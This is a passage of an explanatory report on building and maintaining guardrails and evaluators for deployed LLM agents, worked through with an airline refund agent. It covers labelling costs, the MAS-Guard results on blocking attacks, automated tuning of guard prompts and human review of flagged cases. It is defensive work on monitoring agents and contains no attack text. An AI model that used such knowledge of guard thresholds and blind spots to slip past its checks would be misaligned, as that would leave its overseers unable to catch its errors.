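| With a list of allowed requests | 99 | 37 |
| With a revised list of allowed requests | 47 | 36 |
| With a list of forbidden requests | 488 | 87 |
| With both lists | 20 | 82 |

The first list of allowed requests raised recall from 75% to 90%, and the revision raised it to 95%, without extra false blocks. The list of forbidden requests did much worse on its own, perhaps because it is hard to anticipate everything an agent should refuse. The two lists together caught the most bad messages but more than doubled the false blocks. If the team revised the list after studying mistakes on these same messages, the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones.

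### How many examples to label

Developers need labelled examples to find out whether their rules work, and many don't have them. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2026), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues studied agents in real use between April and November 2025, through interviews with 20 teams and a survey covering 86 deployed systems. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test tasks with known answers and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users.

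Of the five teams that had built a test set, four assembled it from existing material such as logs and support tickets, and one had experts label the answers from scratch. Pan and colleagues report that expert-made datasets took months to collect and label, citing an agent for insurance claims and another that diagnoses software outages. That data was for evaluating the agents as a whole, not just their guards.

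A rough calculation shows why labelling takes so long. Suppose the airline wants to measure its evaluator's recall, which it expects to be about 90%, to within 5 percentage points either way. The number of bad examples it needs is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected recall, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. With p = 0.9 and m = 0.05, n is about 138. If 2% of conversations are bad, the airline has to label about 6,900 randomly chosen ones to find that many. At one minute each, this takes 115 hours, or nearly three working weeks for one person. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple the work.

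The false block rate takes much less work to measure because good conversations are plentiful. About 770 random conversations are enough to estimate a rate near 2% to within 1 percentage point.

A single recall figure can also hide a rule whose violations the evaluator always misses. If the bad conversations were spread evenly over ten rules, the airline would need ten times as many conversations to measure recall for each rule as precisely.

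Invented examples avoid most of this search. If the airline writes the bad conversations itself, or has a model write them, 138 are enough. But invented mistakes may be easier to catch than real ones, so JPMorgan's team had models criticise and improve its invented off-topic questions. A reasonable compromise is to develop a guard with invented examples and test it on real ones.

Nahar, Kästner and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Comfort Zone*, studied Microsoft's product teams through 26 interviews and a survey, in which 182 people answered questions about language model features. About 42% reported depending heavily on synthetic test data because they had limited access to real data. Fewer than 3% of the people who received the survey responded, so the 42% figure may not represent all of Microsoft's developers.

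In the same survey, 76.6% of respondents reported manual effort. This figure doesn't measure how much of their time the work took, although van der Maden and colleagues cite it as the share of effort that teams at Microsoft spend on manual testing.

### Cheaper ways to build the checks

Guards written in ordinary code often take the least engineering time to build. LinkedIn's team found that the model kept making the same formatting mistakes, so they wrote code to correct them. This cost less than prompting the model to fix its own work, and The Decoder reports that the rate of format errors fell to 0.01%. The method suits mistakes that recur in a recognisable form, so it wouldn't have helped with the blunt answers about jobs.

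The Carnegie Mellon team found that many business rules are also simple to check. Even so, Nahar and colleagues found some teams using more expensive model judges where code would have worked better, for instance to check the syntax of generated programs.

In one survey, about 44% of respondents had tried extensive guardrails, which included format checks, text patterns and blocklists. Only 3% had tried them and found them useless. Microsoft maintains standard lists for all its products, which reduces the work for each team. But ready-made guards still need tuning, and one team learned from a user's public complaint that its feature was blocking too much.

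Removing a dangerous tool can take even less engineering time than guarding it. Six of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let their agents read data but not change anything. One such agent investigates faults and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. The airline's agent could likewise propose refunds, but the airline would need staff to issue them.

Coding agents can now write many of the checks. In *MAS-Guard*, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) at Oracle built guards for systems of one or more agents. They had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, write the policies that define each agent's role, the messages it may exchange and the tools it may use. Codex worked from the documentation of six benchmarks and from sample tasks that weren't in the final test.

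With all the guards in place, the success rate of attacks fell from 27–31% to 4–9%, depending on the agent's model, with little loss on harmless tasks. On their own, the coded checks on routes, formats and tools lowered the rate for one model only from 27.1% to 26.4%, because most attacks used permitted routes and valid formats. The tests covered attacks, so they don't show whether the same method would produce good rules against ordinary mistakes.

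Kachuee and colleagues stress that the application's owner still has to review and maintain the policies. Zhang and colleagues found in their airline test that rules written by a model can block correct changes. Coding agents therefore save developers time on writing but leave them more to review.

EVOLVE, a system described in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026), generates guard tools, audits and refines them, and reuses them in later cases. Reuse could also reduce review work if a tool that has passed an audit doesn't need another audit for each case.

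### Tuning and finding the cause

A first version rarely works well enough, so the developer changes the prompt or cut-off and tests again. Kachuee and colleagues automated this for the prompts of three guards. In each round, an agent:

1. reads the guard's recent mistakes and scores,
2. forms a theory about what is causing the mistakes,
3. changes the prompt to fix it,
4. tests the new version on labelled examples, and
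5. keeps the change if the results meet the goals.

The main goal was high balanced accuracy, with at most 1% of good items blocked. The agent couldn't edit the code that calculated the scores, so it couldn't improve its results by changing the test. The team used 2,200 examples from five existing datasets, none of which appeared in the final evaluation.

This saves work on prompts but not on labels. Checking the limit on false blocks alone requires a fair number of labeled examples, because a guard that wrongly blocks none of 300 good items could still have a true false-block rate as high as 1%. Public datasets cover attacks on agents but not an airline's own refund rules. The team tested removing whole layers of guards but not going back to the original prompts, so the benefit of the refinement is unclear.

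Changing the guard's prompt helps only if the prompt is the problem. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, and 17 had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements. One team accepted a tester's criticism that its chatbot was patronising, but couldn't tell whether to change the tone instructions, the persona, the length of the replies or the order of the conversation.

A number can be just as unhelpful, since a groundedness score of 0.5 might result from a poor search, an outdated document, an unclear prompt or a weak model. When one practitioner asked whether bad scores would lead the company to withdraw the product, nobody answered. Another practitioner found it easier to start again than to find the fault.

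One participant's more systematic approach starts with a list of things that must not happen, turns each into a requirement, and ties every test to one requirement. A failed test then shows which requirement was broken. A guard can similarly record which rule an answer broke, instead of giving the answer a single quality score.

Recording the agent's steps also helps. Ge and colleagues describe how users of Anthropic's research agent complained that it missed easy-to-find information. The developers couldn't tell whether the search queries, the choice of sources or the tools were at fault until they recorded each run. If the airline saved the retrieved policy page with every blocked draft, its developers could see whether the agent had found the wrong page or misread the right one.

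### Repairs after a change

Model upgrades can undo some of this tuning. About 40% of the Microsoft respondents reported evaluation problems after changing models. One manager told Nahar and colleagues that any change to the model or prompts meant repeating everything. An engineer on another product said a new model meant rerunning the tests, having people try to provoke harmful output, getting approval from an internal safety board, and comparing the new version with the old one on live users.

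In 2025, Pan and colleagues found similar problems with agents. Prompts, tests and the code around a model often depend on how it behaves, so switching to a better model can break a working product. They cite a team that was building a software development assistant and had to keep older models running alongside newer ones. A small topic gate that the developer hosts is less exposed to this problem, because no outside supplier can change or retire its model.

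The work involved depends on what has changed. For the airline, it might look like this:

| Change | Work on coded checks | Work on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| New model for the agent | Replay recorded conversations to look for new false blocks | Label a new sample, because the agent may make different mistakes |
| New model for the evaluator | None | Rerun the labelled examples and choose the cut-off again |
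| New refund policy | Rewrite and test the affected rules | Update the policy text and relabel the affected examples |
| New booking system | Change the fields that the checks read | Check that it still receives the right records |

*ai engineering pitfalls* points out that a software framework may update its built-in prompts without telling developers, who then see their product behave differently and don't know why. Running the tests on a schedule would catch the change, but only about 30% of the Microsoft respondents had tried it.

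Maintenance can also make an agent's system prompt unwieldy. Among 33 deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues, half had system prompts under 500 tokens, but 12% had prompts over 10,000. The interviews suggest that long prompts often grow as developers add exceptions, policy limits and guard instructions. Any new line can affect how the model follows the older ones, so developers need to test again after each addition.

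### People who review doubtful cases

Human review continues for as long as the agent runs, and it may take more time than the guard itself. Pan and colleagues asked developers of 31 deployed agents how they check their agents' work, allowing more than one answer. People check the work of 74% of the agents, model judges 52% and coded rules 42%. The sample is small, so the true share checked by people could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. Model judges lead coded rules by only three agents. The figures also include checks during development.

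All the interviewed teams that used a model judge also had people check its work. The judge gives each answer a confidence score. Experts review the answers with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores.

Suppose the airline does this with 10,000 conversations, of which 200 are bad. The evaluator marks 1,000 as doubtful, including 160 of the bad ones. Staff read all 1,000 and a random tenth of the other 9,000. At one minute each, these 1,900 reviews take about 32 hours.

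The staff need the random sample to measure what the evaluator misses, because without it they would see only the 160 bad conversations that the evaluator picked out. The sample would contain about four bad conversations, which suggests that about 40 got through in total. But with only four found, the true number could be anywhere from about 10 to 100, so the evaluator's recall could be from about 61% to 94%. The estimate would improve as the airline collected more weeks of samples.

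### Model calls and delay

The amount of compute guards use depends on how often they run. Naik and colleagues' three guards run before every tool step. If each makes one model call, a task with eight steps needs 24 extra calls. With two retries, a single step could need nine guard calls.

Kachuee and colleagues reduce the number of calls by running each guard only where it applies. For example, the guard that checks whether an action matches the user's request skips tools that can only read data. Guards that apply to the same event run at the same time, so the total delay is only that of the slowest one. All the guards use a fairly small open-weight model, whatever model the agent uses.

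The system in *Persona Guardrail* saves computing time by rejecting any request too long for the guard's model to process. Most of the guard's prompts are under 1,000 tokens, so this affects few requests, but it also blocks long requests that are legitimate.

Model calls are often cheap compared with people's time. At the cost Liu and colleagues measured, GPT-6 Sol would check 10,000 answers for about $41. But it would wrongly flag about 2,700 good answers, and if the airline's staff had to spend a minute reviewing each one, that would take 45 hours. A more expensive model that wrongly flags fewer good answers could easily save money overall.

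Some products tolerate delay better than others. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, two-thirds of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background. A check that takes a few seconds would hardly matter for these agents. But speed was the main problem for the two teams building voice agents.

Suppose an airline's chat agent takes eight steps to change a booking. If a two-second check precedes each step, the customer waits an extra 16 seconds. If only two of the steps change anything, checking just those adds four seconds.
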